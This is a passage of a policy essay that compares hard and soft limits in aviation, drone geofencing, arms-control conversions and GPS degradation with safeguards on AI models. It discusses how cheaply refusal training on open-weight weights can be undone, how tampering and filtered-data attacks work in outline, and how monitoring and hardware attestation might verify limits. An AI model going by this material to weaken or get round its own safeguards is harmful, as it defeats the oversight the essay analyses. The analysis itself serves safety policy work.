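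Manufacturers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed such a limit. In *Safety in Avionics* (1999), Evans compares Airbus's "hard" limits with the "soft" ones on Boeing's 777. The clearest difference is in load, which engineers measure in multiples of the aircraft's weight, or G. An Airbus will not exceed 2.5 G, whatever the pilot does with the stick. The 777 gives warnings and makes the controls heavier as the pilot nears a limit, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go beyond it. The 777 also has a switch that gives the pilot direct control.

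Limiting an aircraft's load also limits how steeply it can bank in a level turn, because the load in such a turn is 1/cos(bank angle). The bank angles below come from that formula. Airbus also limits bank angle directly.

| Load | Bank in a level turn | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 G | 37° | An airline pilot may rarely exceed this in a whole career |
| 2.5 G | 66° | Airbus's hard limit; a 777 pilot can continue |
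| 3.8 G | 75° | What the structure should bear, given its 50 per cent safety margin |
| 5 G | 78° | What a China Airlines Boeing 747 went through in 1985 |

The China Airlines crew lost control over the Pacific, and the aircraft fell about six miles in two minutes. The recovery tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed in San Francisco. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the US pilots' union, argued from such cases that pilots should be able to override the computer. He said that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than exceeding 3.8 G does. He proposed a button on the stick that would allow another half a G with each press.

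John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would never have got into that dive, because its software would have given up height to keep its speed. He also thought hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because the pilot can pull the stick all the way back without fear of a stall while the computer finds the best angle for climbing. An extra half a G could tip the aircraft into a stall, and nobody had the data to train pilots to use the button.

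A single aircraft that survived 5 G can't show how many others would break up or stall if their pilots had the same freedom. The main statistic Airbus cites is that loss-of-control accidents are 89 per cent lower for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But those aircraft are newer in many other ways, and Airbus counts the 777 among them, whose pilots can override the protection. The figure is therefore evidence for having limits, but it doesn't show whether they should be hard.

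A "hard" limit in an aircraft's envelope protection restricts only what someone in the cockpit can do. The aircraft can still stall, and its structure can still take more than 2.5 G, but a computer blocks the command. Envelope protection is therefore more like an external safeguard than a gap in a model's knowledge, even though the manufacturer builds it in. It lasts because airline pilots can't rewrite the flight software and most of them don't want to.

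### Air France 447

Airbus says its protections survive any single system failure, but some combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, lost protections in this way over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. At cruising altitude, this can make an aircraft flying at 272 knots appear to be flying at 97 knots.

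The A330's flight computers normally compare three speed readings and use the middle one. If one strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers discard them as well and switch to a different set of control rules with fewer protections. They also switch if the speed they are using suddenly falls by more than 30 knots. The normal rules prevent an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but under the reduced rules it can stall, and the crew has only a warning to rely on.

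AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) gives the French investigators' account. Inconsistent speed readings disconnected the autopilot and changed the control rules, and the pilots then made inputs that destabilised the aircraft. It stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the control system had worked as designed. The protection lapsed because it depended on accurate speed readings, even though nobody had tried to remove it.

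The designers made the protection lapse because it can also be dangerous when it acts on false readings. AirInsight describes a Lufthansa A321 that began descending at 4,000 feet per minute without a command from the crew. Two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air had failed, and the software lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The pilots regained control. European regulators then required a change to the flight manual, and AirInsight questioned whether they should have required a software change instead.

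Operators of AI systems face the same choice with an external safeguard. If an output filter crashes or receives text it can't read, the system can show the answer or withhold it. Withholding is usually safer for a chatbot, but it may not be for an agent that has moved only half of a hospital's appointments to a new calendar.

The A330's crew at least heard an alarm when the autopilot disconnected. The clinic that weakens its model's refusals by training it on consultation notes gets no such warning, because nothing monitors the refusals. The clinic would have to set up its own alarm, for example by running a fixed set of test requests every night and alerting somebody when the model's answers change.

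### Soft Walls

Most envelope protection is meant to prevent mistakes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using the same kind of software against a pilot who meant harm. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) describes his plan, called "Soft Walls". Each airliner would carry a map of forbidden zones, such as lower Manhattan or the area around a nuclear power plant, and track its position by satellite.

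The software would push the aircraft away from a zone, gently at first. If the pilot banked left towards it, the computers would add some bank to the right. Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) quotes Lee describing the critical point, when the pilot is banking left as hard as possible but the aircraft still flies straight. A pilot on a normal route would never notice the system.

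Lee ruled out any override. A switch in the cockpit would be as useful to a hijacker as to the crew. An override from the ground would need a radio link that somebody might break into and a person authorized to use it, who would be another weak point. For the same reasons, he preferred his plan to proposals for landing hijacked aircraft by remote control.

Pilots disliked it. One told Salon that he could accept an aircraft that prevented stalls, but not one that took over navigation. Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, objected more generally in VOA's *Researchers Developing High-Tech Measures Against Airliner Terror Attacks* that any component will eventually fail at the worst possible time, so the crew must be able to overcome it. Lee answered that people are less reliable than computers and computers had made cars safer.

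That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Woerth could accept that computers rarely fail and still want a way to take over when one does. Whether pilots should be able to override the protections is a hard question, because the A321's crew needed to regain control from a faulty protection, while the crew of Flight 447 got more control than they could handle.

Lee conceded several technical problems. A passenger could use a radio to jam satellite positioning, so the system would have to fall back on gyroscopes and airport beacons, and its designers would have to make sure that jamming didn't disable the aircraft itself. If an engine caught fire near a zone, the software might send that engine more fuel to steer the aircraft away. More generally, Lee argued that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, even if the alternative was losing everyone on board. This argument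 is persuasive for Manhattan but much less so for a quiet suburb, and Lee accepted that drawing the zones was partly a political and ethical matter.

Cost was another obstacle, because many airliners of the time had mechanical controls and Lee expected certifying the software to cost more than the software and hardware themselves. By 2003, Boeing was working with him and had asked the Pentagon to fund tests in realistic simulators. Airlines never adopted Soft Walls. The wider idea of overruling a pilot came up again in 2015, after investigators concluded that a Germanwings co-pilot had probably crashed his aircraft on purpose, killing 150 people. *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015) reports that the head of Germany's air traffic control agency suggested reconsidering systems that let people on the ground take over. Soft Walls wouldn't have prevented that crash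 unless someone had drawn a zone around the mountains where it happened.

A recent experiment suggests that the basic mechanism can work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot. The system enforced limits on load, a minimum and maximum altitude, and a geofence, which is a map boundary that software keeps a vehicle from crossing.

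Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if it took over immediately and flew a fixed escape manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. Its safety margin is the closest the aircraft would come to any limit on the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the escape manoeuvre:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × escape

When the margin is large, *λ* is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, *λ* rises towards 1, and at 1 the escape manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. Suppose the minimum altitude is 1,000 metres and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. If the escape manoeuvre accelerates it upwards at 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft will lose another 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres before levelling out. The margin is therefore 750 metres at an altitude of 2,000 metres, and zero at 1,250 metres.

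The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, and the limits held in all of them, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, but the researchers also have a mathematical proof that applies as long as their model of the aircraft is accurate. The pilot could attack the limits only through the controls, much as a user of a hosted model can try to get round its safeguards only by typing. The tests did not cover someone who can change the software. A hijacker in the air would also have a few hours at most to try to break the limits.

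### Drones and their owners

Drone geofencing is the closest case in civil aviation to a restriction on an open-weight model, because the owner can work on the drone for months. Geofencing has held up much worse than envelope protection.

DJI, a Chinese company and a leading maker of consumer drones, introduced software no-fly zones, or geofencing, in 2013. In early 2015, one of its drones crashed on the grounds of the White House. Robohub's *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures* (2015) reports that DJI then announced a mandatory update to restrict flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington. A company can thus add a limit to machines it has already sold if their owners install the update. US senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America, but Fortune (2015) reported that the bill had stalled. *DJI releases public beta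 of GEO* (Schroth, 2016) describes the next version of DJI's system, which still blocked flights but let users override the block in some situations.

Some owners removed DJI's limits without permission. Hobbyists and small companies developed modifications for this and shared or sold them, so owners no longer needed the skill to do it alone. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have also flown large numbers of DJI drones, some with altered software, and an army at war has no reason to follow a manufacturer's map of restricted areas.

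On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking drone flights in its no-fly zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that these would become "enhanced warning zones", based on official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app still warns users, but Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* confirms that the app no longer stops them. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

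The company gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none had made geofencing compulsory. They had chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. The old blocks also got in the way of legitimate users. A pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI to review an application by hand and unlock the drone. Rescue services had to wait too, and DJI's zones didn't always match the official ones.

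DJI also says its system was always meant to educate and never to enforce, which is hard to reconcile with a mandatory update and a licence for unlocking. Its claim that the European change brought no sign of increased risk is also weak evidence, because the change was at most a year old and had only just reached some countries.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that an unauthorised DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting aircraft, which raised doubts about leaving the decision to pilots. The collision shows that some pilots ignore the rules. The old blocks could have prevented it only if DJI's map included the airspace around a new fire.

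Determined owners removed the drone limits, and the manufacturer later withdrew them for everyone because they were inconvenient and no law required them. Debates about AI mostly concern attackers, but the possibility that developers will loosen their own restrictions deserves more attention. A restriction that blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 does, gives the developer a reason to relax it.

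### Separating software and approving changes

Airliners get new equipment throughout their years in service, from radios to passenger wi-fi. Aviation has two main ways to stop this equipment from weakening the systems that keep the aircraft in the air.

First, engineers keep aircraft programs of different safety grades apart so that a fault in the entertainment system can't reach the flight controls. Regulators grade software by what could happen if it failed, from no effect on safety to the loss of the aircraft, and demand more evidence for the higher grades. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Ryan Tseng, a co-founder of the military AI company Shield AI, says that flight and other critical systems should likewise be "segmented off" from language models and other complex autonomous software.

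Engineers already apply this principle to neural networks in test aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a separate monitor that watches an experimental flight controller and hands control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft leaves a set range. That range is narrower than what the aircraft can handle, so the pilot has time to recover. The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest for AI models has the same purpose.

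The second is fresh approval. In the United States, a company making a major change to an approved aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate from the FAA and has to show that the changed aircraft still meets the safety rules. The approval covers a particular modification to a particular type of aircraft. An owner can't assume that a part approved for one aircraft is safe in another, or that two approved modifications will work safely together.

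For an AI system, separation would mean putting the most important limits in programs that the model can't alter, such as the booking server that blocks cancellations. Fresh approval would apply to a whole combination of model version, adapter, document library and plug-ins. If the clinic changed any of these, it would repeat its safety tests before putting the system back into use. Even a small adapter would then trigger a check, although training it takes far less computation than the EU's one-third threshold.

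Aircraft engineers can put flight controls and entertainment on different computers, but this separation doesn't work inside an AI model, because its refusals depend on the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of medicine. The nearest equivalent is research on confining sensitive knowledge to a known set of weights, but it deals with knowledge rather than behaviour such as refusals.

### Where the comparison fails

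Aviation's rules work partly because authorities can find the aircraft. Governments register every airliner, mechanics record each change, and inspectors can ground an aircraft that has an unapproved part. Airlines also lose revenue while an aircraft is grounded. None of this applies to a copy of an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b, on a private computer. No authority has a list of these copies or of what their owners have added to them. Consumer drones fall somewhere between airliners and model files, which may be why regulators put more effort into identifying drones in flight than into locking their software.

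A company that hosts its own model is more like an airline. It knows which versions it is running, can keep records of every change and can withdraw a faulty version. Aviation's approval system could therefore work fairly well for hosted models, but each approval would have to be much quicker because a provider may change a model far more often than an airline rebuilds an aircraft.

The limits also differ in kind. Envelope protection limits what Steffensen, Gabrys and Holzapfel (2019) call protected parameters, such as airspeed, bank angle and load. Sensors measure these many times a second, and a value such as 2.5 G has an agreed meaning. Guardrails needs a formula that is positive when the aircraft is safe and negative when it isn't, and equations that predict where the aircraft will go next.

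Nobody has a formula for whether an answer gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Developers use classifiers and quiz scores instead, but a classifier's output is a neural network's guess, which can be wrong even when no sensor has failed. They also have no equations that predict how a model will behave after fine-tuning. An engineer who tests a wing at several loads can calculate with some confidence what will happen at the loads in between. An evaluator who finds that a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests has much weaker grounds for predicting how it will respond to the next one, especially after someone has trained it on new data.

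## What military equipment shows about built-in limits

Unlike an airline, which wants the limits on its aircraft to hold, a government that has agreed to limit its weapons may later want to remove those limits. It owns the weapons, employs the engineers and can keep visitors out, so it is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and wants to remove its restrictions. The value of such a limit depends on who could undo it, how much money and effort that would take, and whether anyone else would notice.

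### Bombers and submarines under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011 and limited each country's long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not in service. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the limit of 800 as a way to limit "break out". Without it, a country could keep a large reserve of empty launchers and load them soon after leaving the treaty.

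A country could get below the treaty's limits by destroying equipment or converting it so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014) reports an American plan to disable four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, convert 30 B-52 bombers to conventional use and empty 50 missile silos. An official said the government wanted to stay flexible on land, at sea and in the air, which gave it "a bit of a hedge". The Air Force also planned to convert 12 B-52s in storage, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

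Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* in October 2017 that the United States had come down to the limit of 800. The latest reductions came from bombers and submarine tubes. If the 56 tubes and 42 bombers had still counted, the total would have been almost 900.

*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) describes how the engineers altered the B-52s and the submarines. On the B-52s, they cut the circuits that arm nuclear weapons and removed the switches that prepare the weapons for arming. They left the attachment points, because the bombers also use those for ordinary munitions. On the submarines, they removed some components and fixed a steel closure over the top of each tube. The United States wouldn't let Russian inspectors check that the components were gone, and the closure stopped them from looking inside.

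Russia objected that the United States could easily reverse these changes, and argued that converted equipment should keep counting under the treaty until Russia accepted the conversion method. The United States replied that the treaty required the equipment to be incapable of using nuclear weapons, but did not require the change to be permanent. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes were still closed.

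Vaddi and Acton think the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint in Russia's place. The United States had already used a more convincing method on four other submarines, whose missile tubes it converted to launch cruise missiles. Engineers made those tubes shorter and narrower so that a ballistic missile no longer fitted, and Russia agreed that the tubes could not launch one. A model trained to refuse resembles a tube with a cover bolted over it, because the ability underneath is largely intact. A model trained on filtered data is closer to a narrowed tube, since someone would have to rebuild what is missing.

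No equivalent existed for the bombers. Russia proposed that the United States keep converted bombers at airfields with no facilities for nuclear weapons. Vaddi and Acton read this as a tacit admission that no change to the aircraft would settle the matter. Russia had earlier accepted another American bomber, the B-1B, as non-nuclear partly because it was based separately. Vaddi and Acton suggest that a future treaty give each converted bomber a unique identifier and require notice when it leaves the country or joins a major exercise. Such rules are external safeguards for aircraft whose built-in limit can't be made convincing.

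### Undoing the conversions

The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to about 30 B-52s would cost roughly $4.5 million, or about $150,000 per aircraft (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). An official in the bomber programme called the work "relatively easy". But if it started soon after the treaty's limits ended in 2026, it would take until 2029, and the Air Force would have to fit it into a maintenance schedule that it usually sets two years ahead.

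The cost of making the bombers nuclear-capable again is disputed. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who said the work would cost a great deal. It also quotes Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at an aerospace think tank, who thought the necessary wiring was probably still in place. Even if the Air Force's estimate is ten times too low, the cost would hardly stop a government that wanted to restore this capability.

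Whether a rival would notice that a limit had been reversed depends on the equipment. TWZ points out that observers can recognize nuclear-capable B-52s from outside by two prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. A submarine's tubes are much harder to watch, and the American answer to Russia relied on inspections. In August 2022, Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear sites, complaining about unequal access. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States then said it could not certify that Russia was complying. Russia also stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required. The US State Department (2025) told Congress that this removed a principal means of learning which weapons Russia had converted or eliminated. A limit that is easy to reverse needs continuous inspection, and either side could end the inspections much faster than it could rebuild a bomber.

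The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to El Español's *Los planes de rearme nuclear de EEUU tras el fin del tratado* (2026), Russia offered to keep to the old limits if the United States did the same, but President Trump refused because he wanted a new treaty that included China. The Air Force command responsible for nuclear bombers and land-based missiles told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. It could also put more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles, which now carry one each but carried three when they entered service in 1970. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* adds that the Navy could reopen the four closed tubes on each submarine. TWZ noted that the government had announced no specific plans to expand its arsenal.

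The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* argues that the conversions had value. It treats the complaints about irreversibility as a distraction from the treaty's results, which at the time included a combined cut of 429 launchers since 2011. The converted bombers stayed out of the nuclear force for about a decade. The built-in limits would have delayed a reversal somewhat and, on the bombers, made any change visible from outside. But leaving the conversions in place was a political decision, and the engineering could not have replaced it.

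### Judging a missile by what it could become

Arms negotiators can avoid some of these arguments by counting equipment based on what it could do. START, the treaty before New START, counted every missile launcher on a submarine as containing a missile, even if it was empty. New START dropped this assumption to give both countries more flexibility, as the US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) explains.

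Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members have a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket system that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much, and 300 kilometres because that was far enough to matter between close neighbours.

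A missile doesn't have a single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. The speed it gains depends on how much of its weight is fuel (including the oxygen supply that a rocket carries):

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

An imaginary missile carries 3,700 kilograms of fuel, weighs 1,100 kilograms empty and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance reduce its speed by 650 metres per second on the way up. Its range is roughly *v*²/*g*, where *v* is the remaining speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

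| Payload | Speed gained | Speed after losses | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 2,337 m/s | 1,687 m/s | 290 km |
| 500 kg | 2,755 m/s | 2,105 m/s | 450 km |

The maker could truthfully advertise a range of 290 kilometres with a full payload, but the regime's members would still treat the missile as above the threshold. They calculate range from the missile's design, assuming full tanks, and disregard operating restrictions and other external constraints, such as a promise to fly only short distances or a guidance link that works only up to 290 kilometres.

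Iraq bought Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union that could carry almost a tonne about 300 kilometres. Its engineers roughly doubled the range by lengthening the fuel tanks and fitting a much lighter warhead. Iraq fired the altered missiles at Tehran in 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. They were inaccurate, and many broke up on the way down. The conversion reduced quality to some extent, as tampering with an AI model often does, but it let Iraq hit cities that the original missile could not have reached.

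The regime judges equipment by what its owner can readily turn it into. A regulator applying this rule to AI would alter models before testing them, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Vaddi and Acton apply a similar principle to additions. Russia's Tu-22M bomber did not count under New START, because its range was too short and it carried no long-range nuclear cruise missiles. If Russia armed it with long-range air-launched ballistic missiles, the same airframe could strike distant targets quickly. Vaddi and Acton would count every bomber of a given type as soon as any one of them was equipped with such missiles.

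The rule also restricts equipment meant for peaceful use. A rocket that puts weather satellites into orbit can usually also carry a warhead, so countries with peaceful space programmes have trouble buying one. A comparable rule for AI would restrict models that are useful to vaccine researchers whenever the same models could help someone make a weapon.

"Readily" is also harder to define for a model, because nobody can calculate the effect of fine-tuning the way an engineer can calculate a missile's range at each payload.

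Existing export controls on AI often depend more on what a system was designed for than on what it could do. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that controls may cover unlisted software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, such as a weapon. They cover technical information if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance level that is controlled. States interpret these tests differently and generally exempt material in the public domain. A company that trains a model specifically to guide missiles may therefore need a licence, while the publisher of a general model that a buyer could adapt to do the same may not. Controls on certain end uses, such as nuclear weapons, fill part of this gap, but officials have to find out where the model is going. SIPRI notes that software transfers are much harder for authorities to see than shipments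 of goods, and that proving a violation may require digital forensics.

### Correcting a degraded GPS signal

Until May 2000, the US government made its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate for civilians so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. The government reduced accuracy mainly by adding small, changing errors to the satellites' clocks. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 200 nanoseconds puts the calculated distance off by 60 metres. Civilian receivers were normally accurate to within about 100 metres horizontally. Military receivers could remove the errors and were accurate to within about 20 metres.

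Differential GPS overcame the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals without changing the satellites or breaking any code. An operator sets up a station with a receiver at a precisely surveyed location. If the signal makes a satellite seem 60 metres further away than it is, the station broadcasts a correction of 60 metres. A ship in the area receives the same faulty signal, so the correction works there too. The correction also removes much of the natural error, such as that caused by delays in the upper atmosphere.

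Corrections often made civilian receivers accurate to within 1 to 5 metres, better than a military receiver working alone. If errors replace test scores in the formula for the restored share, a corrected error of 5 metres gives (100 − 5) / (100 − 20), or about 1.2. The corrections therefore restored more accuracy than the restriction had removed.

Anyone with a surveyed site and a transmitter could openly provide corrections to the degraded GPS signal, and thousands of users could share the cost. The US Coast Guard ran a network of correction stations to help ships navigate safely, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. When President Clinton ended the degradation, the government replaced a weak limit on everyone with a stronger one that it could direct at an opponent. It said it could deny GPS signals in a particular region if national security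 required it.

Retrieval poses a similar threat to a model trained on filtered data. One station could correct the GPS errors for every receiver in an area because the errors were nearly identical, whereas a filtered model lacks many separate facts and methods that no single correction can supply. How far the GPS lesson applies therefore depends on how easily someone can collect the missing material in a form others can reuse.

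### Locks that disable a weapon

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries in Europe. The weapon won't work until someone enters a code, which the soldiers guarding it don't normally have. Later versions accept only a few wrong codes before they disable the weapon. Their designers also tried to ensure that forcing a way past the lock would damage the weapon so that it couldn't produce a nuclear explosion.

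These locks are meant to delay a thief. The thief would still have the plutonium or uranium, and a government with its own weapons laboratory might eventually reuse it. But if the lock holds for several days, soldiers may recover the weapon. The designers could plan for an attacker with one stolen weapon, limited time and a strong reason not to ruin it.

Someone attacking an open-weight model doesn't face this pressure, because they can copy the file 1,000 times, try a different method on each copy and delete the failures. This is a problem for any model designed to become useless when tampered with, such as the self-destructing models that Henderson and colleagues proposed. The design may still work if every method fails, but the attacker loses only some computing time on each failed attempt.

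Specialised hardware could make failed attempts expensive again. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Developers could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could decrypt and run it. Encrypted copies would be useless to an attacker without a working chip, and each failed attempt to open a chip could destroy it.

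This design protects a model only while no unencrypted copy of its weights exists outside the approved chips, so it would not protect models that developers have already published. Petrie and colleagues say the enclosures would have to withstand attacks by national governments, and they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### Limits on autonomy that exist only in software

Suppose two countries agree that their uncrewed aircraft must get a person's approval before firing. An aircraft that waits for approval may have the same wings, sensors, radios and missiles as one that doesn't, and differ only in a single setting. The owner could change that setting in every aircraft the night after an inspection, with no bolted cover for inspectors to photograph and no factory work for a satellite to see.

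Inspectors could ask to read the software, but the owner would have good reason to refuse, since a rival who knew how the weapon chose targets could learn to deceive it. A demonstration would show only how the weapon behaved that day. If a neural network makes the decision, even full access may not be enough, because nobody can find the relevant rule by reading the weights.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities or would refuse to use them. Rivals would have to believe that this was true of every highly capable system they knew about, and that there were no others. They would also need evidence that nobody had altered a model since its inspection, because anyone who has the weights can easily undo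 refusal training.

An inspector could use cryptography to check whether a weapon was running an approved model. A program can calculate a short number, called a hash, from a file of any size, and changing even one of the model's weights will almost certainly produce a different hash. The inspector could record the approved model's hash and later compare it with the hash of the file on the weapon. Matching hashes would not show that the model was safe, and the inspector would have to trust the computer that reported the weapon's hash.

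The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could provide such a computer. If a military built one into a weapon, the chip could sign a statement about which limits on behaviour were programmed into it, without revealing the rest of the software. The researchers call this use speculative and say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap the chip out in a conflict. An army could prove in peacetime that its weapons waited for approval, then replace the chips once a war began. An army might also reject an enclosure that shrapnel could trigger. According to Patell and Guest, the technology may take several years to develop.

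Petrie and colleagues propose a less ambitious measure for civilian models. Data-centre chips could be set to release a powerful model only to approved chips elsewhere, so a country could show that its civilian systems were running in known civilian data centres and not secretly in weapons. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine the weapons, but the measure covers only models trained on such chips.

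The developer itself may remove the limit. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) report in *Mind the Gap* that commercial AI companies are working with governments and armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. A model's refusal to help with targeting does little to limit a country's forces if the company that trained the model is under contract to remove that refusal. International law also offers little to enforce. SIPRI says that, after years of discussion, states still have no clear shared rules on which military uses of AI should face especially strict export controls, although it suggests fully autonomous weapons as a candidate.

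### Comparing hardware with model weights

| | Military hardware | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each bomber or missile needs its own materials and factory work | Anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost |
| Inspection | Inspectors can count, measure and look inside, if the owner lets them | Inspectors can check that a file is unchanged, but can't read its abilities from the numbers or rule out other copies |
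| Cost of reversal | About $150,000 for each converted B-52, by the Air Force's estimate | Less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals; unknown for well-filtered knowledge |
| Visible traces | Antennas, test flights, work at maintenance depots | Usually none until someone tests the model |
| Recall | The owner can ground or rebuild the units it holds | A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights |

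The missile regime's rule of judging equipment by what it could become applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on finding or inspecting anything. The submarine tubes also give developers a reason to leave a capability out, where they can, rather than cover it up. Leaving it out is easier to defend, although someone with enough resources can restore the capability in either case.

Arms inspection is a model mainly for inspecting AI chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well countries had verified compliance with nuclear agreements. The strongest verification system for each of three kinds of agreement had no known major failures. An earlier system, designed mainly to check the nuclear sites that countries declared, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments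 then strengthened that system considerably. Baker concludes that inspecting the specialised chips used for large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if researchers first develop secure methods that don't expose companies' secrets.

Tracking chips in known data centres would help to verify who is training the largest models, but it would do much less to protect the restrictions inside them. O'Brien and colleagues used two chips to run their long attacks on filtered models in less than a day. An inspector who tracks thousands of chips in those data centres would not notice two others in an office.

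### The case against these comparisons

Khlaaf and colleagues object that concern about hypothetical biological, chemical and nuclear weapons uses has led governments to focus AI policy on computation thresholds and the release of weights. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, with deadly results for civilians. A comparison with nuclear bombers could reinforce this focus by making it seem most natural to plan for the rarest danger.

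They also doubt that guarding the weights achieves much, because outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model's answers or use the answers to train an imitation. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but controlling the weights still has some use, since someone who has only the answers can't directly change the original model or remove its refusals. They propose, among other things, leaving personal information out of the training data of commercial models so that the models can't help to identify targets. That is also a built-in restriction, and an army could get round it by supplying the personal data itself.

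Another objection is that the military cases involve few owners and scarce materials. The United States has 76 B-52s, and only a few governments could use a converted one. A popular open-weight model has millions of downloads. Copy protection on games and films may be a closer precedent, because one skilled person can remove it for everyone else.

It is also easy to select and interpret the cases in different ways. A critic of built-in restrictions can point out that restoring a B-52 costs very little, while a supporter can reply that nobody restored one for about a decade. Both would be right, because the result depended on a treaty, and the people who download AI models have signed no comparable agreement. The military record can help a regulator decide what to ask about a restriction, but estimating how long it will last requires testing the model and knowing who will have access to it.
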